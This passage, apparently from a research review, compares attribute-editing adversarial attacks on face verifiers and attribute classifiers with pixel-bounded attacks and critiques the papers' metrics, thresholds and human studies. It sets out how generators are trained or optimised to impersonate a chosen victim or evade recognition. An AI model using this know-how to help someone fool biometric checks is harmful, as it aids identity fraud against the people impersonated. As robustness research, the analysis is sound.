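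Each mixed entry must lie between its original and edited values, which might suggest that the finished face must also lie between the original and the edited photograph. Qiu and colleagues suggest something close to this when they write that the result resembles both images because the pair constrains the interpolation. The constraint is weaker than it sounds, because the decoder adds many entries together. Suppose one number in the picture is the sum of three entries:

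| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original map | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| Edited map | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Lowest mixture | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Highest mixture | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.7 |

The sum can range only from 0.7 to 1.1 with one shared weight, but from 0.1 to 1.7 with a separate weight for each entry. The attacker can choose whichever value of each entry helps, which takes the result well beyond both pictures. Because the feature map has 401,408 entries and the picture has only 37,632 numbers, the attacker may be able to produce small changes in many pixel patterns, including some unrelated to the attribute. Qiu and colleagues did not measure how many of these patterns StarGAN's decoder can produce.

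Qiu and colleagues show example images in which a single weight moves from 0 to 1. These images look reasonable, but they use uniform mixtures and no adversarial loss, so they do not establish that optimized mixtures would also look reasonable. The decoder learned to generate faces from feature maps that the encoder produced, and an optimized mixture may not resemble any of those maps.

Two parts of the method limit this freedom. The gap between the feature maps is small wherever the edit has little effect, so changes there must be faint. The smoothness penalty also discourages weights that vary sharply between neighboring positions in the 28-by-28 map, each of which corresponds to a patch of 4 by 4 pixels. But the penalty ignores differences between channels, so the attacker can still choose 512 weights, one per channel, even when β is perfectly smooth. The AttGAN attack of Joshi and colleagues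 has only five or six values to adjust.

Pictures of the changes support the claim that the edit guides the attack. Qiu and colleagues show that SemanticAdv's changes concentrate in the regions associated with the edited attribute, while those of CW, the pixel-bounded attack they use for comparison, spread evenly over the face. They do not report what share of the change falls inside the edited region. Pale skin, one of the most successful edits, covers the whole face, so the edited region barely limits where the changes can fall.

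### Whether the attribute causes the error

StarGAN's ordinary edits all fail at a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, so Qiu and colleagues attribute SemanticAdv's success to the adversarial perturbation that interpolation adds. A verifier that accepts an attacker's photo with SemanticAdv's eyeglasses would have rejected the same photo with the eyeglasses StarGAN ordinarily adds.

The results at the looser threshold also support this. For 1,277 of the 1,280 people, the cosine-loss ResNet-101 accepted all 17 faces as the victim. Earrings, a smile and pale skin have little in common visually, and it is hard to see how each could make nearly anyone resemble an arbitrary stranger. The attribute seems to supply a difference between two feature maps, which the attacker then uses to impersonate the victim. The choice of attribute matters more at the stricter threshold, but this may be because some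 edits change the feature maps more than others.

An attribute-vector attack can more fairly be called an attribute edit than SemanticAdv can. Joshi and colleagues search only faces that the editor can produce from some attribute vector, though extreme values may make them look odd. SemanticAdv's mixture of feature maps has 401,408 separate weights and will usually not correspond to any attribute vector. Its loss also has no term that measures whether the requested attribute is still visible in the finished face. If the weights near the mouth move towards 1, for example, a requested smile can fade.

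Qiu and colleagues' best evidence that SemanticAdv does more than add pixel noise to an edited photograph is a comparison with a baseline that does only that. They edited faces with StarGAN and then attacked the pixels with CW, and the results transferred less well to other verifiers than SemanticAdv's faces did. This suggests that StarGAN's decoder gives the changes a different structure from CW's. That structure may have nothing to do with eyeglasses or hair colour, however, because any change that passes through the decoder might transfer better.

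A person looking at the finished picture may still see an ordinary edit, which may be enough for an attacker who has to avoid suspicion. The distinction matters more for Qiu and colleagues' other aim, analyzing how robust face verifiers are to individual attributes. A 90% success rate for pale skin would show that an attacker can hide an effective change in that edit, but not that the verifier makes mistakes when people become paler. Three years after SemanticAdv's publication, *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition (2023)* noted that researchers still had no consensus on how to study this kind of robustness.

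Restricting β would test how much the attack depends on the attribute. The attacker could share one weight across all channels at each position, which would leave 784 weights and prevent the selective mixing in the three-entry example. If the success rate stayed high, the attack would depend mainly on the edit's location and strength, whereas a sharp drop would mean it depends mostly on the separate channel weights. A second test could replace the edited feature map with the original map plus random differences of the same size at each position. If these random differences caused verification errors as often as real edits do, the named attribute would have contributed little beyond the appearance of the picture.

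## Choosing attributes for each image and training the editor to deceive

At a strict threshold, SemanticAdv succeeds with some attributes and fails with others, and the attacker finds out which only by running the full search for each one. Khedr and colleagues' attack, SAA-StarGAN, ranks the attributes for each photograph beforehand and edits only the top one or two, but it still relies on a fixed editor. Other researchers train the generator to produce deceptive faces, so most of the computation happens before the attacker has chosen a photograph.

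### Two scores for an attribute

Let xᵢ be the photograph x after StarGAN has changed attribute i, and let F(x) be the recognition model's embedding of x. The cosine score is the drop in similarity that the edit causes:

sᵢ = 1 − cos(F(x), F(xᵢ))

For the probability score, Khedr and colleagues train the face verification model to predict attributes. If Pᵢ(x) is the probability that the retrained model gives to attribute i, the score is the change that the edit produces:

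pᵢ = |Pᵢ(x) − Pᵢ(xᵢ)|

Suppose adding eyeglasses to a face gives an image with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to the original, while paler skin gives 0.80 and a smile 0.95. Subtracting each similarity from 1 gives cosine scores of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05, so the attacker adds eyeglasses, or adds eyeglasses and makes the skin paler. Scoring an attribute takes one pass through StarGAN and one through the recognition model, which is far less computation than the hundreds of optimization steps SemanticAdv runs for an attribute.

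The cosine score suits dodging, where any large move away from the owner's embedding helps. Impersonation requires moving the embedding towards a particular victim, and the score doesn't measure direction. It may still be useful there, because an edit that moves the embedding far probably changes many entries of the feature maps, which gives the attacker more options.

The probability score is less closely tied to identity. StarGAN's training rewards edits that an attribute classifier recognizes with confidence, so a well-executed edit should move the probability from near 0 to near 1 for any attribute. Earrings could score as high as eyeglasses, although they change much less of the face. Differences between scores may partly reflect how well StarGAN performs each edit.

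### Fusing two layers of one face

SemanticAdv mixes feature maps from one layer, computed for the original and edited faces, whereas SAA-StarGAN fuses features from two different layers, both computed for the edited face. A small network called an attention module calculates the fusion weights from the features themselves. Because this fusion doesn't use the original face, it can't weaken the edit by mixing unedited features back in, as SemanticAdv's search can.

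In the black-box version, the attacker has no gradients to follow. Khedr and colleagues return to mixing the features of the original and edited faces, and use a linear search, which tries candidate values in order, to find a successful mixture. This search is practical only with very few adjustable values, so it has much less freedom than SemanticAdv, which can adjust 401,408 weights.

### What the 80.5% refers to

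The abstract of the January 2023 preprint reports a success rate of 80.5% against black-box models and a lead of 35.5% over existing methods for impersonation. Both figures come from a single transfer test, in which Khedr and colleagues made the faces against an ArcFace model and tested them on IR50-CosFace, a 50-layer network trained with a different loss.

| Attack | Success from ArcFace to IR50-CosFace | SAA-StarGAN's lead |
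|---|---|---|
| SAA-StarGAN | 80.5% | – |
| MI-FGSM | 69.7% | 10.8 points |
| SemanticAdv | 45.0% | 35.5 points |

The lead is therefore in percentage points and is over SemanticAdv alone. In relative terms, SAA-StarGAN succeeded 79% more often than SemanticAdv. The phrase "existing methods" is misleading because SAA-StarGAN's lead over MI-FGSM, a pixel-bounded attack from 2017, is less than a third as large. The abstract of the journal version, published later in 2023, omits both figures. Khedr and colleagues report there that SAA-StarGAN outperforms four kinds of attack, including gradient-based and patch-based ones, in both impersonation and dodging.

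### How much the ranking adds

The 35.5 points cannot be credited to ranking alone, because SAA-StarGAN also differs from SemanticAdv in how it mixes features and in how many attributes it may edit at once. Khedr and colleagues run a fairer test, which replaces the ranking with a random choice and keeps the rest of the attack the same. They conclude that predicting the important attributes significantly affects success in both white-box and black-box settings. But random choice is easy to beat. Eyeglasses and pale skin work well for SemanticAdv on most faces, so an attacker who always picked one of them might get much of the benefit without ranking.

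*Adv-Attribute*, by Jia, Yin and colleagues, gives a separate measurement with a StyleGAN editor. The attack trains a small noise generator for each of five attributes: smiling, eyeglasses, mustache, blurriness and pale skin. At every training step it updates only the generator whose attribute has the largest marginal gain,

gain(i) = F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S)

where S is the set of the other attributes and F is the negative of the adversarial loss. The ranking can therefore change during training, whereas SAA-StarGAN scores the attributes before the attack begins. In an ablation, Jia and colleagues removed the selection and kept the other components. They made the faces on two recognition models and tested them on a third, with 1,000 pairs of attacker and victim for each dataset.

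| Dataset | Target model | Without selection | With selection | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ | IR152 | 44.1% | 46.3% | 2.2 |
| | MobileFace | 49.1% | 49.9% | 0.8 |
| | FaceNet | 30.7% | 31.9% | 1.2 |
| CelebA-HQ | IR152 | 43.7% | 44.3% | 0.6 |
| | MobileFace | 46.4% | 50.2% | 3.8 |
| | FaceNet | 28.6% | 31.8% | 3.2 |

Selection helped in all six comparisons, by 2 points on average. The smallest gain was six pairs out of 1,000, which could easily be due to chance. Jia and colleagues write that selection slightly increases the attack's strength. Ranking may matter more in SAA-StarGAN, which edits one or two attributes, than in an attack that can combine all five.

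Ranking the attributes can't raise the final success rate if the attacker can try them all, since the attempts will include the top-ranked one. For SemanticAdv against the softmax ResNet-101 at a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, a perfect ranking would have raised the success rate by about 23 percentage points over choosing an attribute at random. Ranking is most useful against a system that locks an account after a few failed attempts.

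### Training a generator to impersonate one person

StarGAN's own training can include the deception. Kakizaki and Yoshida (2019), in *Adversarial Image Translation*, keep its three loss terms and add a fourth, which rewards the generator when the target model recognizes the edited face as a chosen victim t. With x̃ = G(x, b) as the edited face, and the same notation as for StarGAN, the generator minimizes

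L_G = −R(x̃) − log C(b | x̃) + 10 · ‖x − G(x̃, a)‖₁ + λ · L_tar

L_tar = max(max_{i≠t} zᵢ(x̃) − z_t(x̃), κ)

Here zᵢ is the model's score for person i before the final softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities. The constant κ is −0.3, so L_tar stops falling once the victim's score leads every other score by 0.3. If the victim scores 4.0 and the nearest rival 3.9, L_tar is −0.1, and the generator can still lower it by widening the gap. If the nearest rival scores 3.5, L_tar is already at its minimum of −0.3.

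Once the generator is trained, an attack takes one pass through it, with no search, but each victim requires a new generator. Kakizaki and Yoshida trained ten generators for a system that recognizes 10 people (case A), one for each person. For a system that recognizes 100 people (case B), they trained generators for five randomly chosen victims.

The target models output a name from this fixed list. Each is a pretrained VGG16 or ResNet-50 with a new final layer, which Kakizaki and Yoshida trained on 20 CelebA photographs per person. They tested three edits: hair colour, heavy makeup and eyeglasses. The attack's average success rate was about 90%. The table shows the eyeglasses results and the models' accuracy on unedited photographs and on ordinary StarGAN edits (λ = 0).

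| Target model | Accuracy, unedited | Accuracy, ordinary edits | Attack success, average | Lowest and highest victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 10 people | 97% | 85% | 83% | 74–94% |
| ResNet-50, 10 people | 100% | 93% | 93% | 78–100% |
| VGG16, 100 people | 95% | 73% | 96% | 94–98% |
| ResNet-50, 100 people | 96% | 75% | 86% | 50–97% |

Kakizaki and Yoshida infer from the ordinary edits that the models are robust to a simple change of attributes. This overstates the robustness of the larger system, which loses more than 20 points of accuracy under these edits. But any wrong name counts as an error for an ordinary edit, whereas the attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular name, so the fourth loss term evidently accounts for most of the attack's success.

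Success also varied widely by victim, from 50% for one to 97% for another with ResNet-50 and 100 people. The average covers only five victims, so another five could have given a noticeably different figure. The test photographs were new, but the attackers were all people on the system's list, so the experiment does not cover attackers the system has never seen.

Faces made for one model deceived the other only 22% to 38% of the time. To raise this rate without access to the target's weights, Kakizaki and Yoshida used dynamic distillation. They trained a substitute model to reproduce the target's outputs on real and generated faces, trained the generator against the substitute, and kept repeating the two steps. In case B, success rose to 82% to 89% against VGG16 and 69% to 73% against ResNet-50. The attacker has to send the target new faces throughout this process, so the method would be difficult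 to use against a service that limits queries or returns only a yes or no.

To check whether people still recognized the original person, Kakizaki and Yoshida showed crowd workers 100 pairs of original and adversarial faces, with five workers for each pair. In 76.6% of the answers, the workers said both pictures showed the same person. It is hard to know how much of the remaining 23.4% the attack caused without answers to the same question about ordinary StarGAN edits or about two genuine photographs of one person.

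### The argument about certified defences

A certified defence guarantees that no change below a stated size can alter the model's output. Kakizaki and Yoshida argue that attribute edits are too large for such guarantees to cover. They tested randomized smoothing, a method that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019. The defender adds random Gaussian noise to the photograph many times and outputs the most frequent answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p under noise of standard deviation σ, the output can't change within an L2 distance of

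r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ at 125 and 255 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, Kakizaki and Yoshida found that every certified radius was below 630.

That ceiling comes from the experimental settings as well as from the models. The experiments used 1,000 noisy copies per image and allowed an error probability of 0.001. Even if all 1,000 copies give the same answer, the defender can claim only p ≥ 0.001^(1/1000) ≈ 0.993, which gives a radius of about 628 at σ = 255. With 100,000 copies, the limit would be about 970.

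A more serious problem is that two of the three average edit sizes Kakizaki and Yoshida report are many times larger than the largest possible L2 change. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, so that maximum is 255 × √150,528, or about 98,900. The table shows the change per pixel value that the averages for the 10-person VGG16 would imply if they are plain L2 sizes, and if they are squared L2 sizes.

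| Edit | Published size | Typical change per number, plain | Typical change per number, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 14,739 | 38 | 0.3 |
| Eyeglasses | 3,589,136 | impossible | 4.9 |
| Makeup | 461,290,430 | impossible | 55 |

If the figures are squared sizes, the average change of hair colour has an L2 size of only about 121. That is well below the largest certified radii, which contradicts the claim that every edit exceeds them. But a change of 0.3 per pixel value would be invisible, far too small to turn black hair blond. Neither reading fits all three edits, so the published sizes can't support the argument.

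The conclusion is probably still right. The StarGAN that Liu and colleagues measured had a typical reconstruction error of 18 per number, or an L2 size of about 7,000 in an image of this format, so an editor of similar quality would exceed a radius of 630 without any deliberate change.

Exceeding the radius only removes the guarantee, so the smoothed model may still give the correct name. Kakizaki and Yoshida compare the size of their changes with the radius but don't report how often their faces deceive the model. They acknowledge that the defence is not broken, since its guarantee doesn't cover changes this large.

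### PrivacyNet

An extra loss term can also protect the match to a person's identity. Mirjalili, Raschka and Ross (2020), in *PrivacyNet*, want a photograph that face recognition software still matches to its owner but from which other software cannot infer gender, race or age. Their generator resembles StarGAN and minimizes

L_G = L_real + 4 · L_attr + 4 · ‖M(x) − M(x̃)‖² + 4 · ‖x − G(x̃, a)‖₁

L_real falls as the critic rates the output more realistic, and L_attr = −log C(b | x̃) falls as the attribute classifier gives the wanted labels b a higher probability. M is the normalized embedding from VGG-Face, a pretrained recognition model, so the third term penalizes any change in the person's embedding. The last term is StarGAN's cycle-consistency loss with a smaller weight.

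A user can flip gender or race, move the face into one of three age groups, or combine these changes. Counting no change as an option, there are two options for gender, two for race and four for age, which gives 15 combinations that alter at least one attribute. Mirjalili and colleagues trained the generator on CelebA and MORPH together because most faces in CelebA are white and most in MORPH have African ancestry. The race labels cover only these two groups.

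Mirjalili and colleagues tested only software that they had not used in training. For gender and race, they report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of mistake are equally common. When the user chose to hide gender, the equal error rate rose to between 20% and 40% for a commercial classifier and above 60% for two academic ones, AFFACT and IntraFace. For race, it rose from about 1% to about 20% on two datasets and about 10% on two others. The average error in predicted age stayed near 5 years when the user left age unchanged and reached 15 to 20 years when the user chose the oldest group. Choosing the middle group had almost no effect.

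Mirjalili and colleagues treat a larger error as better, but for privacy the ideal equal error rate is 50%, where the classifier does no better than chance. If the rate is above 60%, an observer who knows that the person has hidden their gender can reverse the classifier's answers and be right more than 60% of the time. Hiding only selected attributes reduces this risk, because the observer may not know which ones a given person chose.

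Face matchers could still recognize people well in the edited photographs. Mirjalili and colleagues tested one commercial matcher and two public ones, and on four datasets the curves of correct against false matches stayed close to those for the unedited photographs. When they trained the same network without the matching term, it misled gender classifiers more strongly and produced more realistic faces, but matching became much worse. Gender and race are closely tied to the features that identify a person, so a generator trained without that term tends to change the identity when it changes them.

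PrivacyNet's images can contain visible artifacts, and Mirjalili and colleagues left a study with human observers for later work. Without that study, it is unclear how often the classifiers were mistaken. This uncertainty matters less for privacy than for robustness, because the user benefits whether or not the classifiers were mistaken, as long as the software can't recover the hidden attribute.

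### Small adapters for each pair of faces

Recent attacks train only a small part of a generator. In *Adv-TGD*, Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026) freeze all the weights of Stable Diffusion 2.1, a text-to-image model, and add LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices, to the layers where the text description influences the image. They train new adapters for each pair of attacker and victim over 65 iterations.

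In each iteration, the model adds noise to the compressed code z of the attacker's photograph and estimates a clean code ẑ from the result. The attack then blends the two codes,

z_blend = m ⊙ ẑ + (1 − m) ⊙ z

and decodes the blend into a picture. The mask m is close to 1 on the parts of the face that matter most for recognition and falls to 0 in the background. The formula resembles SemanticAdv's mixture of feature maps, but the weights in m are fixed before the optimization, and the attacker adjusts the adapters instead. The loss pulls the embedding towards the victim and away from the attacker, with further terms for image quality and for agreement with the text.

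Ahmadieh and Karimian report an average black-box success rate of 85.90% across four recognition models, 6.25 percentage points above Adv-CPG, the strongest earlier semantic attack in their comparison. They criticize earlier diffusion attacks for relying on iterative optimization and fine-tuning for each target, and *DiffAttack* (2026) makes a similar criticism. Yet training new adapters for every pair is also iterative and specific to the target. It takes much less computation than training ten complete generators, as Kakizaki and Yoshida did, but the attacker still has to repeat it for each new face.

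The text description also makes the success rate harder to interpret. A vision-language model writes the description from the victim's photograph, covering hairstyle, facial structure and accessories. The description conditions the diffusion model in every iteration, although the loss term that compares the picture with the text takes effect only late and has little weight. If this conditioning gives the edited face some of the victim's appearance, part of the 85.90% success rate may come from real resemblance.

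## Comparison with pixel-bounded attacks on a known model

When the attacker can compute the target's gradients, an attack that edits attributes can at best match CW's success rate. Joshi and colleagues found that CW deceived their gender classifier on every test face, and Qiu and colleagues found that it deceived all four of their verifiers for every attacker. Attribute edits matched or nearly matched these rates. But the attacks worked under very different limits, so similar percentages don't imply equally strong attacks.

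### The gender classifier

Joshi and colleagues compared their attribute-vector attacks with three pixel-bounded attacks and a spatial attack, which tries a grid of rotations and shifts of the photograph. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Limit on the attacker | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-attribute edit | Range of attribute values | 1.0% |
| Single-attribute edit | Range of attribute values | 14.0% |
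| CW, L-infinity version | L-infinity change of 1.74 | 0% |
| PGD | L-infinity change of 1.74 | 26.2% |
| FGSM | L-infinity change of 1.74 | 91.6% |
| Spatial attack | Default rotations and shifts | 41% |

All six attacks targeted the same classifier. Joshi and colleagues set the pixel budget at 1.74 to match the largest change in their multi-attribute edits, and describe this as a fair comparison.

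The two attribute rows give only the best single-attribute and multi-attribute results. Of the ten optimized attribute attacks on this classifier, six brought its accuracy below PGD's 26.2%, but the AttGAN attack with five attributes was weaker than both PGD and the spatial attack.

The results of CW and the best attribute edit differ by five faces out of 500, too few to rank the two attacks with confidence. Joshi and colleagues call them comparable. They also concede that an attacker who can change only a few attributes is weaker than one who controls the pixels, at least when both optimize the same loss. Their attack uses CW's loss, so CW best meets this condition among the pixel-bounded attacks.

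### What a budget of 1.74 allows

Joshi and colleagues scale pixel values from −1 to 1. A uniform grey image is 0 everywhere on this scale, so it differs from any photograph by at most 1 in each value. An attacker with a budget of 1.74 can therefore erase the face completely.

The attacker may even replace it with another person's. Let x be a photograph of a man and y a photograph of a woman, and multiply every number in y by 0.74, which lowers its contrast by about a quarter. At every position p,

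|xₚ − 0.74 · yₚ| ≤ 1 + 0.74 = 1.74

so the faded photograph of the woman is within the budget, whatever the man looks like. If the classifier recognizes just one such faded photograph of each gender, the best possible attack within this budget leaves it with an accuracy of 0%. PGD's 26.2% therefore measures how badly PGD searched. It doesn't measure how hard the classifier is to deceive.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for researchers who test defences, includes two relevant checks. Under very large changes, accuracy should fall to chance, which is about 50% for two labels. As the allowed change grows, attacks should eventually reach 100% success. FGSM fails both checks here, and PGD fails the second.

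Joshi and colleagues don't give PGD's step size or number of steps, so the exact fault is unknown. The steps may have been too short. For example, twenty steps of 0.01 can move a number by at most 0.2 from its starting point, so the cap of 1.74 would hardly matter. Steps that are too long can also fail, because the gradient at one point is a poor guide to what happens far away. The checklist recommends trying several step sizes and doubling the number of steps to see whether the success rate still rises, and either test would probably have exposed the problem.

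It is stranger that the classifier supposedly still identified the right gender in 91.6% of faces after FGSM. A single step of 1.74, clipped to the valid range, leaves every pixel value either between −1 and −0.74 or between 0.74 and 1, which would hide almost all the shading of the face under a pattern of gradient signs. Some trace of the label may survive in that pattern, but it seems more likely that Joshi and colleagues used a much smaller step.

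CW reduced accuracy to 0%, which this budget allows, but may have done so with changes far smaller than 1.74. For attacks without a fixed bound, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends reporting the size of the change instead of the success rate, but Joshi and colleagues report only the remaining accuracy.

The comparison therefore doesn't show that attribute edits are stronger than pixel attacks. The best pixel attack did at least as well, and the two that did worse were allowed changes large enough to replace the face. The 1.0% is still a strong result, because changing three attribute values succeeded on 495 of 500 faces.

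The spatial attack is a closer match in the number of controls, since it also has three, a rotation angle and two shift distances. It left the classifier at 41%. However, its default range may be much narrower than the −3 to 3 of the Fader attributes, and it searches a grid instead of following a gradient. Unlike a rotation, an extreme attribute edit may also change the gender that a person would see in the photograph.

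### Flipping attributes by changing pixels

Pixel attacks designed for attribute classifiers avoid most of that ambiguity. Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016) introduced the fast flipping attribute (FFA) method in *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* They trained a separate 16-layer network for each of 40 CelebA attributes. Each network outputs a score f(x), which training pushes towards 1 if the attribute is present and −1 if it is absent. The sign of the score is the decision.

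Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018), in *Facial Attributes*, extended FFA to a single network that predicts all 40 attributes. The attacker gives the chosen attribute a target score of 0 and keeps the other scores as targets for themselves. For a network with one output, the loss is ½f(x)² and the step that reduces it is

x̃ = x − ε · f(x) · ∇f(x)

The published formula lacks the minus sign, but without it the score would move away from 0. For a photograph scored for "young", the step lowers a score of 0.6 and raises a score of −0.6. The attacker doesn't need to know the true label. FFA also changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient, so pixels that hardly affect the score stay almost the same, whereas FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount.

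In the faster version, the attacker computes the direction once, doubles ε until the decision flips, and then runs a binary search for the smallest ε that works. At each step, the iterative version changes each pixel value by at most 1 on the scale from 0 to 255, then recomputes the gradient.

Rozsa and colleagues limit the change by perceptual similarity instead of pixel distance. Their score, PASS, first aligns the two images to discount small shifts and rotations, then computes SSIM. They count an image as adversarial only if PASS is at least 0.95. The table shows how often the iterative attacks flipped initially correct decisions for 1,000 CelebA photographs and all 40 attributes.

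| Networks | Attack | No limit | PASS ≥ 0.90 | PASS ≥ 0.95 | PASS ≥ 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, Euclidean loss | FGSM | 56.6% | 45.8% | 40.5% | 18.3% |
| | FFA | 65.7% | 63.6% | 59.7% | 47.0% |
| Separate, softmax loss | FGSM | 88.5% | 78.5% | 67.5% | 21.9% |
| | FFA | 80.5% | 80.4% | 78.4% | 64.8% |
| One network for all attributes | FFA | 84.3% | 81.9% | 73.8% | 49.9% |

On the softmax networks, the more effective attack depends on the budget. FGSM flips more decisions when there is no limit, but FFA flips about three times as many as FGSM at a PASS of 0.99.

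The results also vary by attribute. On the separate networks trained with Euclidean loss, the attacks could flip "young" and "big nose" on most photographs but never "wavy hair" or "wearing necklace". These failures probably reflect how the attack searches those particular networks, much like PGD's failure on the gender classifier. Rozsa and colleagues concluded in 2016 that networks for some attributes are generally robust, but this is doubtful because an unlimited attack should always be able to flip a decision if the network ever gives the other answer. On the single network for all attributes, which was slightly more accurate, FFA produced adversarial images for almost every attribute.

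A network's wrong decisions were easier to flip than its correct ones. On the single network, iterative FFA flipped 94.6% of wrong decisions at a PASS of 0.95, compared with 73.8% of correct ones. Success rates that count any change of label should exclude photographs the network initially misclassified, because otherwise corrections count as successful attacks.

Flipping one attribute can change others too. On the single network, attacks on goatees, mustaches and sideburns also changed the "no beard" decision in more than 70% of cases. An attribute editor might change these decisions together by visibly shaving the face, but when people can't see the pixel change, the link must come from the classifier. An experimenter could use this difference to check whether an edit of nose shape makes a gender classifier err or changes the gender that the picture shows.

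### SemanticAdv and CW on face verifiers

Qiu and colleagues compared SemanticAdv with CW on the same four verifiers, at the same thresholds and with full access to gradients. Both attacks reached 100% success at all three false positive rates, but SemanticAdv had 17 attempts per person and CW had one. The table compares CW with the average for a single SemanticAdv attempt at the strictest rate, 1 in 10,000. The last column converts that average into the number of people, out of 1,280, for whom one randomly chosen edit would fail.

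| Verifier | SemanticAdv, best of 17 | SemanticAdv, average | CW, one attempt | Expected failures of one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, softmax | 100% | 83.53% | 100% | 211 |
| ResNet-101, softmax | 100% | 76.64% | 100% | 299 |
| ResNet-50, cosine | 100% | 95.57% | 100% | 57 |
| ResNet-101, cosine | 100% | 91.13% | 100% | 114 |

With one attempt each, CW is clearly more reliable at this threshold. At 1 in 1,000, the gap nearly disappears because a single SemanticAdv edit succeeds at least 98.98% of the time on average.

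Qiu and colleagues argue that the best-of-17 figure is the fair comparison because the choice of attributes is one of their method's advantages. Against a known model, the extra attempts only add computing time, but they add a lot. SemanticAdv may run 500 optimization steps for each edit, or 8,500 in total, while CW runs at most 1,000.

Both attacks score 100%, so their success rates can't rank them. A stricter threshold or a cap on the size of the change might have shown a difference, but Qiu and colleagues instead compared how the resulting faces looked.

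### Which faces people preferred

Qiu and colleagues recruited 77 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and collected 2,620 judgements. In each trial, a participant saw an original photograph and an adversarial version of it for two seconds, in random order, and then chose the one that looked more reasonable. Each participant could complete at most 50 trials, and five people judged each adversarial image.

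Participants chose the SemanticAdv image over the original in 39.1% of trials and the CW image in 30.3%. If they had no preference, each figure would be 50%. Both attacks therefore produced faces that looked worse than the originals, and CW's looked worse more often.

Suppose participants notice a flaw in a share s of the trials, always choose the original in those trials, and guess in the rest. They would then choose the adversarial image in (1 − s)/2 of all trials, which gives s = 22% for SemanticAdv and 39% for CW.

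Qiu and colleagues report the same margin of error, ±1.96 percentage points, for every result. This is odd, because the margin should depend on the percentage and the number of trials, and 1.96 is also the standard multiplier for a 95% confidence interval. If each attack received half of the judgements, the margin on the 8.9-point gap between them would be about 3.6 points. The true margin is probably wider, since judgements by the same person or of the same image are not independent, but the preference for SemanticAdv is unlikely to be due to chance.

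Qiu and colleagues generated the faces in their example figure at their strictest distance threshold, 0.30, so that the perturbations would be visible. This threshold forces CW to make larger changes than an ordinary one would. They also kept CW's penalty weight fixed, whereas the original method searches for the smallest successful change. A better-tuned CW might have produced faces that looked less artificial.

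In a second test, at a generation rate of 1 in 1,000, participants chose SemanticAdv's faces in 45.4% of trials. Qiu and colleagues call this very close to random guessing, but 50% falls outside their margin of error. They give no figure for CW at this setting. CW also needs smaller changes here than at the strictest setting, so its advantage or disadvantage could be quite different.

The question participants answered also limits what the result shows. A face with rosy cheeks can look reasonable and still be an obvious edit of the photograph beside it. Unlike the crowd workers in Kakizaki and Yoshida's study, participants didn't judge whether the two images showed the same person. The example faces in the supplement all have edits to rosy cheeks, smiles or pale skin, so the result may not extend to eyeglasses or heavy makeup.

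Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, list this study among several that don't adequately measure whether people notice an attack. They find that such studies usually omit at least one safeguard, such as checking participants' attention, screening participants or calculating the sample size in advance. They report that Joshi and colleagues didn't evaluate image quality at all.

Fazlija and colleagues propose a stricter test, which requires evidence that adversarial and real images look alike, rather than just a failure to find a difference. People rate how modified each image looks, and the average rating for adversarial images must be within 0.2 of the average for real ones. With 346 participants, they tested six attacks on ImageNet photographs, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models, and none passed. They didn't test attribute editors on faces, but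 their result is a reason to doubt that edits generally go unnoticed just because a few published examples look natural.

### Choosing a common budget

A shared cap on pixel distance can't make the comparison fair. A cap of 8 on the 0–255 scale would exclude StarGAN because its reconstruction error alone exceeds that limit. A cap large enough for an editor to add dark spectacles would let a pixel attack redraw the whole face. Any cap in between would still restrict the attacks differently, since an editor makes a few large changes while a pixel attack can spread small ones across the image.

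For pixel attacks, perceptual distance is an improvement on ordinary pixel distance, which Rozsa and colleagues point out is highly sensitive to small geometric shifts that leave a picture plausible. PASS corrects for these shifts by aligning the images, but it still measures similarity to the original. Even with no edit requested, StarGAN and AttGAN return faces with an average SSIM below 0.85. Alignment wouldn't remove blur or colour errors, so many of these faces would probably miss the 0.95 cutoff. PASS also penalizes added eyeglasses because they are visible, although an attacker may not mind them being seen.

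Human judgement comes closer to what an attacker needs, if researchers ask the right questions. Fazlija and colleagues require that people give the original and adversarial images the same label and find them similarly natural. So for impersonation, people should still recognize the attacker and not the victim, and for a gender classifier, they should still see the same gender.

Effort needs a separate limit. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) plots the success of each attack, or the size of the change it needs, against the number of queries to the model. In the same plot for SemanticAdv, the query count would include the steps for all 17 edits, even those that fail. The number of faces submitted to the real system is a different measure of effort, which matters little if the attacker has an exact copy of the verifier but much more if the attacker relies on transfer.

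The most informative comparison would fix the number of optimization steps, let each attack submit one face, and count a success only if the verifier accepts the face and people still see a natural-looking photograph of the attacker. Qiu and colleagues report some of this evidence, but at different settings. They give success rates for both attacks at 1 in 10,000, without human judgements. Human judgements of both attacks are available at the threshold of 0.30, where they report no white-box success rates. At 1 in 1,000 only the human judgement of CW is missing, so adding it would allow a comparison of both success and appearance.

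## Comparison on unseen models and commercial face services

SemanticAdv and CW both succeeded for every attacker when they could use the verifier's own gradients. Qiu and colleagues then made faces against each of their four verifiers, tested them on the other three, and sent some to commercial services. SemanticAdv clearly outperformed CW in these tests, with the higher success rate in nearly all of them. Other groups that later reran SemanticAdv often found it weaker than pixel-bounded attacks.

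### Three combinations of thresholds

Qiu and colleagues kept only the faces that had deceived the model used for the optimization, then measured what share of them also deceived another model. The table gives their results for faces made against the softmax ResNet-101. In each label, the first word refers to the false positive rate used for generation (G-FPR) and the second to the rate used for testing (T-FPR). "Loose" means a rate of 1 in 1,000 and "strict" means 1 in 10,000.

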